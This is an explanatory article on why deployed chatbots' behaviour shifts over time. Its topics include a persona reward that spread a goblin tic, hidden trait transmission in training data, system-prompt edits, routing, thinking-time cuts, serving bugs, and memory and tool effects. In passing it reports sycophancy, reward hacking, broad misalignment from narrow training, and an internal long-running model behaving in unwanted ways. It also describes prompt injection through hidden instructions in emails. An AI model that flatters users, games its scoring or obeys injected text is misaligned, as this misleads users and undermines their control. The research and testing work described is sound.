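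The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but training adjusts a model's weights, and the model uses the same weights in every conversation. Training it to mention goblins more often after one prompt can therefore also change what it writes after others.

Reused training data can carry the habit further. OpenAI describes a loop, which works like this:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain goblins, so the model produces the word more often.
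3. OpenAI uses some of the model's answers as example answers in later training.
4. A model trained on those examples produces goblins more readily, even before any reward has acted on it.

A search of the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 found many containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were relevant. The examples could therefore have carried the habit into GPT-5.5, but how much they contributed is unknown because OpenAI hasn't reported a training run without them.

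A rough calculation can show when such a loop matters. Let *h* be the rate at which ordinary human writing mentions goblins, *m* the rate in the current model, *s* the share of example answers that come from that model, and *r* the factor by which the reward then multiplies the rate. The next model's rate is *r*(*sm* + (1 − *s*)*h*). Suppose the reward doubles the rate. If 30% of the examples come from the old model, the habit settles at 3.5 times the human rate. If 60% do, the habit keeps growing from release to release, because *rs* is 1.2, which is greater than 1.

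Now suppose OpenAI removes the reward, so that *r* is 1, but still takes 60% of its examples from the previous model. The excess over the human rate then shrinks by only 40% with each release, so the habit continues after the reward is gone unless somebody also removes examples of it from the data.

### Why GPT-5.5 had goblins without the Nerdy personality

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions of the creatures fell. This removed a prompt from the product but left the model's values unchanged. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without it.

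GPT-5.5 had the habit because its training began before OpenAI had found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already learned from examples that contained them. The reward may also have acted on GPT-5.5 directly, but the post doesn't separate the two effects.

Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed the model's references to goblins. The model was already trained, so OpenAI used the quickest remedy, as it had with the flattery, and wrote an instruction. Willison (2026) quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless clearly relevant. The line appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for people who want the goblin references.

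That instruction was for Codex, but the file-format goblin with the necktie appeared in a long ChatGPT conversation. TidBITS reported the conversation in May, after OpenAI's explanation. To stop such mentions, the writer added "And don't mention goblins!" to the custom instructions.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a trained behaviour survives an instruction against it. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted every one. When they used a system prompt to instruct it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them. Before this training, the model accepted none under the same prompt.

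Filtering the data can also fail to stop a trait from spreading. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, told one model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except plain numbers and trained another copy of the model on what remained. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, got a similar effect with paraphrases of ordinary text. Training on them raised the preference for an animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of that animal.

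It isn't clear how far this applies to GPT-5.5. Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when both models had the same base model or closely matched ones, and OpenAI didn't say in its post whether GPT-5.5 shared one with its predecessors. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added values. Nobody has shown that verbal tics pass between models this way. Still, finding no goblins in the training data doesn't prove that the next model won't mention them.

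### Goblins in small models

OpenAI observed the spread during its ordinary training. The goblin case prompted Zhao and colleagues to test it under controlled conditions. They trained two small models on answers that always mentioned a goblin, changing only the system prompt before the examples. They counted how often the models mentioned goblins under that prompt and under others. They did the same for three other behaviours, and training both models on all four behaviours with each of 15 prompts produced 120 fine-tuned models.

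When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers with that prompt and 39.4% with others. When the training prompt was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly appeared only with that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 points higher than with others. The researchers explain that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant, which influences its answers under every prompt. A habit therefore spreads when training changes this persona, but spreads little when it is trained under a persona very different from the default. The measured distance between the personas predicted how narrowly a behaviour spread, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in the other model, Llama-3.1-8B.

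This seems to contradict OpenAI's observation that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy setting, but training history may explain the difference. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model to mention goblins, first with no system prompt and then again with a specific one. The figures below are the percentages of answers that mention goblins, averaged over three specific prompts.

| Training | With the specific prompt | With other prompts |
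|---|---|---|
| Specific prompt only | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| No system prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 72.8 | 68.0 |

The gap between the two columns falls from about 63 points to about 5 when the model has already been through the first stage of training. Much of that fall is unsurprising, since the first stage had already put goblins into 46.4% of answers under other prompts. But the second stage raised that figure by another 21.6 points, whereas the same training on a fresh model left it at 0.4%. If OpenAI's example answers had already made goblins part of the default style, a later reward for them in the Nerdy setting would have spread more easily.

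The two findings are also more similar than they look, because both habits were heavily concentrated. In the first row of the table, goblins are about 160 times as common with the training prompt as without it, and in ChatGPT the ratio was about 78. OpenAI detected the spread because it measured proportional growth across an enormous number of answers. The experiment is still an imperfect match, because it used small models and example answers, while the goblin habit in ChatGPT began with a reward.

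Zhao and colleagues also limited the habit's spread by penalizing the model during training whenever its answers without a system prompt moved away from the original model's. The goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%.

### Changes that a word search can't find

Mentions of goblins did little harm, and anyone with access to the conversations could count them, but outsiders still had trouble investigating the habit. Just before OpenAI published its explanation, the LessWrong forum post *goblin mode 24 hours later* reported short tests of five GPT-5 models. Asked ten times for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. Ten answers from GPT-5.5 about fantasy and adventure also contained no goblins. The author took the results as evidence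 against a cause in training, but training was the cause.

The prompts were unlike the longer conversations in which users saw the creatures mentioned, and the samples were small. If 5% of answers mention a goblin, there is a 60% chance that none of ten answers will.

Counting alone also can't identify a tic. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a tic as a recurring expression with only a weak connection to what the conversation needs, so a tester has to judge whether each use fits, as OpenAI did with the frogs. Wu, Li and colleagues also warn that a list of banned words can change a model's wording without changing its judgements.

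*the goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the case, argues that OpenAI noticed this leak only because it was a single noun. It says that less visible leaks, which would be shifts in formatting, confidence or the framing of ambiguous questions, are probably much more common. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the goblins how common they are, and OpenAI's investigation contains no evidence that the Nerdy reward made answers less accurate.

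Training for a warmer style has made other models less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the model's answers in real conversations in a warmer tone, trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on them. They then tested the models on factual and medical questions and on resistance to conspiracy theories. Error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

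Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. Three of the models had a second version trained on cold, concise rewrites of the same conversations, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals to 13 points lower. The warm rewrites included validating language, which may have taught agreement directly, but errors also rose on questions where the user had expressed no belief. A developer could not have found this change by searching for a word, and would have missed most of it by running only the standard tests.

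Training can also spread good behaviour. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of training for traits such as honesty and openness to correction. Their model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than a model that had the same total amount of training without this addition. When the added training used only health conversations, the model also improved on non-health tests of deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

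In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming. Why such narrow training has such broad effects "remains contested", according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), so developers have no settled theory for predicting, before a training run, which habits will spread beyond the task being trained.

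## Changes made without retraining: instructions, routing, thinking time and serving

OpenAI could only suppress GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins with an instruction, because training had already put the habit into the model's weights, the values that stay fixed once training ends. A company can change the answers people get without changing any weights. It can edit the instructions, send messages to a different model, shorten the reasoning, or introduce a fault into the software that runs the model.

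*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, describes GPT-5 as the point at which routing, safety mechanisms and reasoning settings became part of what the public calls the model. It also says this blurring of the line between the model and the system around it was deliberate, which is harder to support because OpenAI named the component models in the GPT-5 System Card.

### Instructions

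On 22 January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context. The log entry's title, "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update", makes the cause unusually clear. The entry doesn't include the old or new prompt wording, or any measurement of the effect.

Nineteen days later OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant again, this time to make it "more measured and grounded in tone". A researcher who tested the app on 15 January and 15 February would have seen the combined effect of both changes. Testing the API on the same dates could have separated them, because the February update also reached the API, where ChatGPT's system prompt doesn't apply.

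Instructions can also change what ChatGPT does. In May 2025 OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system instructions so that the model would call the image generator when a user wanted a picture.

One measurement of how much a single line in a system prompt can matter comes from Anthropic rather than OpenAI. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, telling the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

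Anthropic singled out the 3% result from a broad set, so the average effect was probably smaller. Still, an instruction about length made the model worse at programming, and the first set of tests missed it. Anthropic had already observed that Opus 4.7's wordiness made it smarter on hard problems, so the limit may have cut text the model was using to work through them. OpenAI's January prompt was also meant to change style, and nobody outside the company knows whether it changed anything else.

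### How GPT-5's router chose a model

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, ChatGPT's version consisted of a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that picked one of them for each message. OpenAI said the router took into account the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this".

OpenAI kept training the router after launch, using data that included when users switched models manually, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. The router could therefore change gradually between announced updates, leaving no clear date when ChatGPT changed. The first two signals depend on what users like. If users tend to switch away from slow answers, the router may learn to direct more questions away from the reasoning model, including some that need it.

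Suppose the reasoning model is right 90% of the time and the fast model 70%. If the router sends 30% of questions to the reasoning model and chooses them at random, overall accuracy is

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 70% = 76%.

If the share falls to 10%, accuracy falls to 72%, even though neither model has changed. If the router fails and every question goes to the fast model, accuracy is 70%.

A real router tries to pick the questions that need reasoning. Suppose that 70 questions in every 100 are easy, and both models get 90% of those right. The other 30 are hard. The reasoning model gets 27 of them right and the fast model only 7, which keeps the two averages at 90% and 70%. The result now depends on which questions the router sends to the reasoning model:

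| Questions sent to the reasoning model | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30, all of them hard | 90% |
| 30, chosen at random | 76% |
| 30, all of them easy | 70% |
| 10, all of them hard | about 77% |

A router that chooses well can do slightly better by sending 10 questions to reasoning than a random one does by sending 30. This makes routing commercially attractive. It also means that even if OpenAI published the share of messages that get reasoning, outsiders could not work out how accurate ChatGPT was from that share alone.

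### The failure at launch

On 8 August 2025, the day after GPT-5 launched, Sam Altman wrote that its router, the "autoswitcher", had been out of commission for part of the previous day, "and the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). He also promised to adjust the "decision boundary", which determines whether a question goes to the fast model or the reasoning model, and to show more clearly which model was answering. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported a further promise of more access to reasoning. People who tried GPT-5 on its first day and again that weekend may therefore have been comparing a broken router with a repaired or adjusted one.

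*GPT-5s Are Alive*, Zvi's collection of reactions to the launch, quotes a user who felt unable to evaluate GPT-5 and asked, "What is gpt5? what is the underlying router?" Another user had decided to pick the reasoning model for everything.

Some users suspected that OpenAI was using the router to steer expensive requests to cheaper models, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes*. The suspicion was understandable, because OpenAI had at first sharply cut paying customers' allowance of reasoning requests. But figures that Altman posted, quoted by Willison (2025), suggest the opposite for most users. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%. Before GPT-5, people had to find the reasoning models in a menu, and hardly any did. The router probably gave many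 of them better answers to hard questions than they would have got by choosing a model themselves, but it annoyed the minority who already knew which model they wanted.

*GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who studies routing, said getting a router to work well can be as hard as building Amazon's recommendation system. Jiaxuan You suspected, but couldn't confirm, that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and that the combined answers contradicted each other as a result. OpenAI's description of the router doesn't mention splitting queries.

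OpenAI soon let subscribers choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, and then withdrew automatic switching in stages. On 11 December 2025 it ended automatic switching for Free and Go users, whose messages then went to GPT-5.2 Instant by default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* interpreted this as a cost cut that OpenAI hoped people wouldn't notice. Because GPT-5.2 came out the same day, anyone who compared the free product's answers before and after would have had trouble separating the effects of the new model from those of the lost reasoning.

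In March 2026, OpenAI moved the switch into a "Configure" menu for subscribers and left it on for those whose last chat had used Auto, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT could therefore handle the same question differently for two people on the same plan, depending on what each had last selected.

Jiaxuan You and several of the executives Goldman interviewed expected routing to last. But OpenAI had planned from the start to merge GPT-5's parts into a single model. A month after GPT-5.6 Sol took over both jobs for Plus and Pro users, OpenAI retired ordinary automatic switching for them too.

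### Routing people in distress

In September 2025 OpenAI began using the router for safety. When part of a conversation showed signs of acute distress, ChatGPT sent it to a reasoning model. On 3 October, after retraining GPT-5 Instant to respond better to such messages, OpenAI began sending them to that model instead if the user had selected Auto or any model without reasoning. OpenAI judged that GPT-5 Instant now handled them as well as GPT-5 Thinking and could help people sooner.

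A suicidal user might therefore have got a slow answer from one model in September and a quick answer from another in October. Both the routing and the training of GPT-5 Instant had changed, so a difference between the answers can't be attributed to either change alone.

The rule also applied to people who had deliberately picked an older model. Subscribers could still select GPT-4o that autumn, but GPT-5 Instant would answer when they wrote about wanting to die. Someone testing GPT-4o in the app could therefore end up scoring GPT-5 Instant on questions about suicide and GPT-4o on questions about cooking. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but the tester had to ask at the right moment in the conversation.

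The case for overriding the user's choice of model is strong here, because someone in a crisis is badly placed to compare models and OpenAI had evidence that some of its models handled such conversations worse than others. But the detector can make mistakes. It may miss someone who describes despair indirectly, or flag a novelist's dialogue and switch models in the middle of a chapter.

### Thinking time

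On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on its Standard and Light settings because, it said, users preferred faster responses. The same change accidentally reduced thinking time on Extended, the setting for people who wanted more reasoning. OpenAI made another small cut to Standard on 3 February and restored Extended the next day, 25 days after the mistake.

The models' log has no separate entry for 10 January. OpenAI described all three changes in an entry dated 4 February but did not say how large any of them was. For more than three weeks, subscribers who chose Extended got less reasoning than before under the same label and could not have learned this from the log.

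Shortening a model's thinking time can please most users while making its answers less accurate. Suppose a model solves 96 of 100 questions with 30 seconds of reasoning, and would solve 90 of those 96 with only ten. If the provider cuts the time to ten seconds, 90 correct answers arrive 20 seconds sooner and six become wrong. The shorter setting could easily win an A/B test, because users get 15 faster correct answers for every new error and may not recognise the errors.

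The six questions aren't spread evenly. People who choose a long setting probably do so because their questions are hard, so they would lose the most from a cut in thinking time that looked harmless on average. That makes the accidental change to Extended more worrying than the deliberate one to Standard.

The same thinking-time label can mean different amounts of reasoning on different models, because OpenAI tunes each model separately and warns that thinking times aren't comparable between them. Extended on GPT-5.4, for example, may mean less reasoning than Extended on GPT-5.2.

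Anthropic made a similar trade-off in the same period. On 4 March 2026 it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, the model was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks at medium effort. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product, but users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on the default. On 7 April it reversed the decision, which it called "the wrong tradeoff".

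A second problem had started by then. A change on 26 March was supposed to delete a model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete the reasoning at every later turn as well, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April, six days before it added the line about length. The three changes affected different users at different times, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that reported symptoms varied widely as a result. At first, Anthropic did not reproduce the problems through staff use or evaluations. Testing its API would not have revealed them either, because the API was unaffected.

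### Usage limits and plans

ChatGPT can also switch users to another model when they reach a message limit, as when it moved subscribers from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI can change this fallback model without changing the main one. In May 2025, for example, it replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini as the model free users got after reaching their GPT-4o limit.

Switching to a smaller model at a usage limit affects heavy users most, and researchers can be among them. In August 2025 OpenAI raised the limit for GPT-5 Thinking to 3,000 messages a week. Once a user reached it, ChatGPT switched to GPT-5 Thinking mini. Suppose a research team put 5,000 questions through one account in a week, and that the main model was right 90% of the time and the mini 80%. The team would measure 86% accuracy, which is not the accuracy of either model. If it had arranged the questions by subject,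 the last subjects would look harder than they were. A casual tester with a new account may never reach the fallback model that heavy users rely on every day.

According to OpenAI, the name "GPT-6" in the Chat tab covers Sol, Luna and Astra, the last of which runs the Pro reasoning option. The October 2026 update against flattery reached free users, but Plus and Pro subscribers received it only in the fallback model, which they use after their allowance runs out. Two subscribers who disagree in November about whether GPT-6 flatters people may therefore both be right, if only one of them is using the fallback.

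### What companies gain from these adjustments

Changes made without retraining can be fast, as OpenAI showed when it edited the prompt overnight to reduce the flattery. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, told Goldman that a system of several models also lets its owner upgrade one piece without disrupting the rest or retraining an enormous model.

Reasoning also takes time and computing power, which costs money, and at ChatGPT's scale small savings per answer add up. Companies can reasonably use less computing power on a question about boiling eggs so they can use more on a proof. Users benefit too if the alternative is a lower message limit or a longer wait.

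Such changes hurt people who have tested the product and then rely on it. For example, a clinic's staff might have tested GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025, found that the Extended setting caught nearly all the drug interactions in their sample while Standard missed too many, and required everyone to use Extended. From 10 January, staff following that rule would have been getting less reasoning than they had tested. Even if ChatGPT had improved on average for other users, that would not have helped the clinic.

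If OpenAI had promptly announced its change, the clinic could have repeated its test, and the announcement would have taken very little effort. But a company can't announce a change it doesn't know it has made. Anthropic's remedies after April 2026 were partly aimed at such accidental changes. It promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changed Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might reduce intelligence, it also promised gradual rollouts and a waiting period to find problems.

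### Serving faults

On 20 February 2024 ChatGPT began to write nonsense. One answer included the words "grasp-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type", according to Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024). The cause was a bug in what OpenAI called an optimization to the user experience, which it had made without releasing a new model.

A language model handles each token as a number, and OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) explains that the bug made the model choose slightly wrong numbers. Even a small error can produce an unrelated word, because neighbouring numbers needn't stand for words with similar meanings. If 5,001 stood for "door" and 5,002 for "jelly", an error of one would replace "door" with "jelly". Each wrong token also affects the ones after it, so the errors compound.

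The underlying fault was in the inference kernels, small programs that do the model's arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs). They gave incorrect results on certain GPU configurations. OpenAI identified the issue seven minutes after announcing an investigation and reported normal service about seven and a half hours later. It didn't publish the share of answers affected.

In August and early September 2025, three bugs made Anthropic's Claude models worse in ways that at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic runs Claude on chips made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and has to get equivalent results from all three. The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The other two caused errors in the step that picks tokens, which could put Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.

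Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that the misrouting began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. The share grew from 29 August and peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August, a figure that InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports. If an affected answer were right 60% of the time and a normal one 90%, the bug would lower average accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point at the initial rate, which few tests could detect, and by almost five points at the peak.

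A bug that affects a small share of requests can still reach many people. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 50 would have a 33% chance of encountering the bug at least once. The actual requests weren't independent because routing was "sticky", so a server that had handled one message was likely to handle the follow-ups too. Some users therefore got a run of bad answers while others got none, and each group could doubt the other's account.

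Many customers believed that Anthropic was saving money by serving a weaker model at busy times. The company denied it: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load" (quoted by Willison, in *A postmortem of three recent issues*). Outsiders can't check this directly, but the technical detail and the published percentages make the denial more credible. The denial doesn't rule out deliberately reducing reasoning to make the product faster, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's default setting six months later.

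In its incident notice *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. What users could report depended heavily on where they bought the model. At its peak, the misrouting affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, and on Google's Vertex AI it affected fewer than 0.0004%, or one in 250,000. A programmer who used Claude Code through Vertex wrote on the forum Hacker News that they had never noticed any degradation.

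## Tools, memory and long conversations

In the cases so far, answers changed because a company changed its product. Answers can also change while the model and its settings stay the same, because much of a model's input text now comes from outside the company.

### What each function added

Most benchmarks give a model one complete question and score one answer. Each function below gave the model new text to process and new actions to take, which introduced failures that this kind of test can't detect.

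| Function | New text for the model | New action | Failure that single questions miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Web pages | Choosing queries and pages | The answer is right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday because a page changed |
| Running code | Files, results, error messages | Writing and running programs | A program runs without errors but skips half the rows of a spreadsheet |
| Connected apps | Emails, calendars, bank records | Sending an email, moving an appointment | The model obeys an instruction that a stranger hid in an email |
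| Memory | Notes on earlier chats | Writing and revising those notes | A wrong note from March spoils an answer in June |
| Agents on websites | Pages that change after each click | Filling in forms, paying | A small early mistake carries through all the later steps |

The hidden instruction in an email is an example of prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in text the model will process while doing another task. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens and has to determine which parts to follow. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to such attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the opportunities for attack have also grown. According to OpenAI, since 29 September 2026 an event in a connected app, such as a new message in a channel, can start an automation, so text from outside can trigger ChatGPT while the user is away.

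Small error rates add up over the many steps of an agent's task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 50-step task without a mistake only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Agents should do better than this because they notice and repair some of their errors, but they can't always undo actions such as payments.

Long tasks can also bring out behaviour that doesn't appear in short tests. OpenAI had an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited use inside the company, it behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on this behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring.

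### Counting the configurations

Suppose ChatGPT has eight features that can each be on or off: search, code, saved memories, past chats, custom instructions, email, calendar and voice. That gives 2⁸ = 256 configurations. Asking 500 questions ten times in each configuration would produce 1.28 million answers. Adding four settings for thinking time would raise the totals to 1,024 configurations and more than five million answers.

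Testers don't have to try every configuration. If a fault arises from an interaction between only two features, six well-chosen configurations are enough to cover every pair of features in all four on-and-off combinations. Twelve are enough to cover all combinations of every three features. Testers still need to ask questions that trigger the fault.

A user's history is much harder to cover in testing because it is text, which can vary practically without limit. Two people with identical settings may have memories with no sentences in common.

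Published results cover only a few configurations. In August 2026 OpenAI ran its safety tests for updated GPT-5.6 models at the lowest reasoning settings, because most usage happens there, and its capability tests at the highest. Both choices make sense, but the two sets of scores together don't describe any single configuration that people use. The name GPT-5.6 Sol also covered two versions at once, as GPT-6.2 Sol did. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the July version stayed in Codex and ChatGPT Work while the August version went into ordinary chats.

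### Errors that tools removed

The new functions also removed errors that the 2022 model could hardly avoid. It had no information about events after its cutoff date, and it multiplied long numbers by predicting digits. A model with search and code can look up last week's election result and run a program to multiply the numbers exactly.

For the August 2025 release of GPT-5, OpenAI measured the effect of search. The table gives the percentage of factual claims in long answers that were wrong. It combines OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

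| Test | GPT-5 reasoning model, no browsing | GPT-5 reasoning model, browsing | o3, no browsing | o3, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| LongFact-Objects | 1.4 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| FActScore | 3.7 | 1.0 | 24.2 | 5.7 |

Browsing reduced errors in every case, and by far the most on FActScore, which tests models on writing biographies. It removed about three quarters of both models' errors there, probably because biographies depend on details that are rare in training data. The choice of model mattered even more, since GPT-5 without browsing made fewer errors than o3 with browsing on all three tests.

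In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of the GPT-5 reasoning model's claims in response to real questions were wrong, compared with 12.7% of o3's. GPT-5's error rate was at least four times its rate on the benchmarks with browsing. The benchmarks ranked the two models correctly but greatly underestimated how often users would encounter an error.

Tools can also be unavailable, and the number of errors then depends a lot on whether the model guesses. In a test of literature reviews without internet access, GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong, about half the rate of GPT-4o, according to a news report on the website Human Progress. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test with short factual answers, the small GPT-5 reasoning model answered 22% of the questions correctly and the older o4-mini 24%, so a score for correct answers alone would rate them about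 equal. But the GPT-5 model declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong.

### Memory from 2024 to 2026

ChatGPT's first memory system, introduced in 2024, kept a list of notes called saved memories. It added notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". On 10 April 2025 ChatGPT also began to draw on all of a subscriber's past chats, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024, later updated). That June, free users got a lighter version with only short-term continuity between chats.

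The 2025 system included the first version of what OpenAI calls dreaming, a background process that reviews past chats and writes memories without being asked. In June 2026 OpenAI made a new version of this process the basis of the whole system. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how the process revises memories over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The older saved memories often went out of date and could contradict one another (Thurrott, 2026).

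ChatGPT's new memory system scored 82.8% on OpenAI's own test of factual recall, up from 67.9% for the 2025 system, according to *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory System with “Dreaming” Architecture to Cut Stale Context* (2026). The new system still failed about one question in six.

Automatic memory also makes tests harder to repeat. A tester could read the list of saved memories and copy it to another account, but with dreaming, the model may receive different notes from the same account a week later, even if nobody has changed the settings. Deleting a chat may not remove its influence, because OpenAI says a memory saved from it is stored separately. Testers can use Temporary Chat, which neither uses nor updates memory, but those tests don't show how memory affects other people's answers.

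Studies of other memory systems have found errors in both storage and retrieval. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined two open agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, after they had processed earlier conversations. When the agents stored a proposal that the user had never responded to, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user in 86–100% of cases. For example, if an agent suggests a Thursday flight and the user changes the subject, the agent may record that the user flies on Thursday. Hermes also kept outdated values after 27–47% of revisions. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems retrieved notes irrelevant to the question and that models then gave those notes too much weight.

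### How memory affects flattery

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how real people's chat histories affect sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 American students used the researchers' chatbot for their ordinary questions. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, all based on Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by other users to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

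Each model answered without any history, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile made from that history. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
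| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For the first three models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the full history it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the details about the user. If so, a company could make its product more flattering by changing how it presents memories to the model, without retraining the model.

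GPT-5.1's result suggests that newer models may resist this, but *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) later found an effect in all 14 models it tested, including GPT-5.2. The study used 3,298 messages written for invented users, each meant to draw the model into agreeing when it shouldn't. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

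A profile of somebody else made little difference. A long conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.5 points, so the profile's effect didn't come from the extra text. When the researchers put that conversation between the profile and the message, the profile's effect fell to 3.9 points. A test run at the start of a chat may therefore find more flattery than one run later. The study used neat, invented profiles, while real memories can be sparse or wrong, so its figures show how sensitive the models are, not how often ChatGPT flatters its users.

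### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. A test that sends only the first message would miss this failure.

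That autumn OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. But in May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses had improved by a further 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harm to others.

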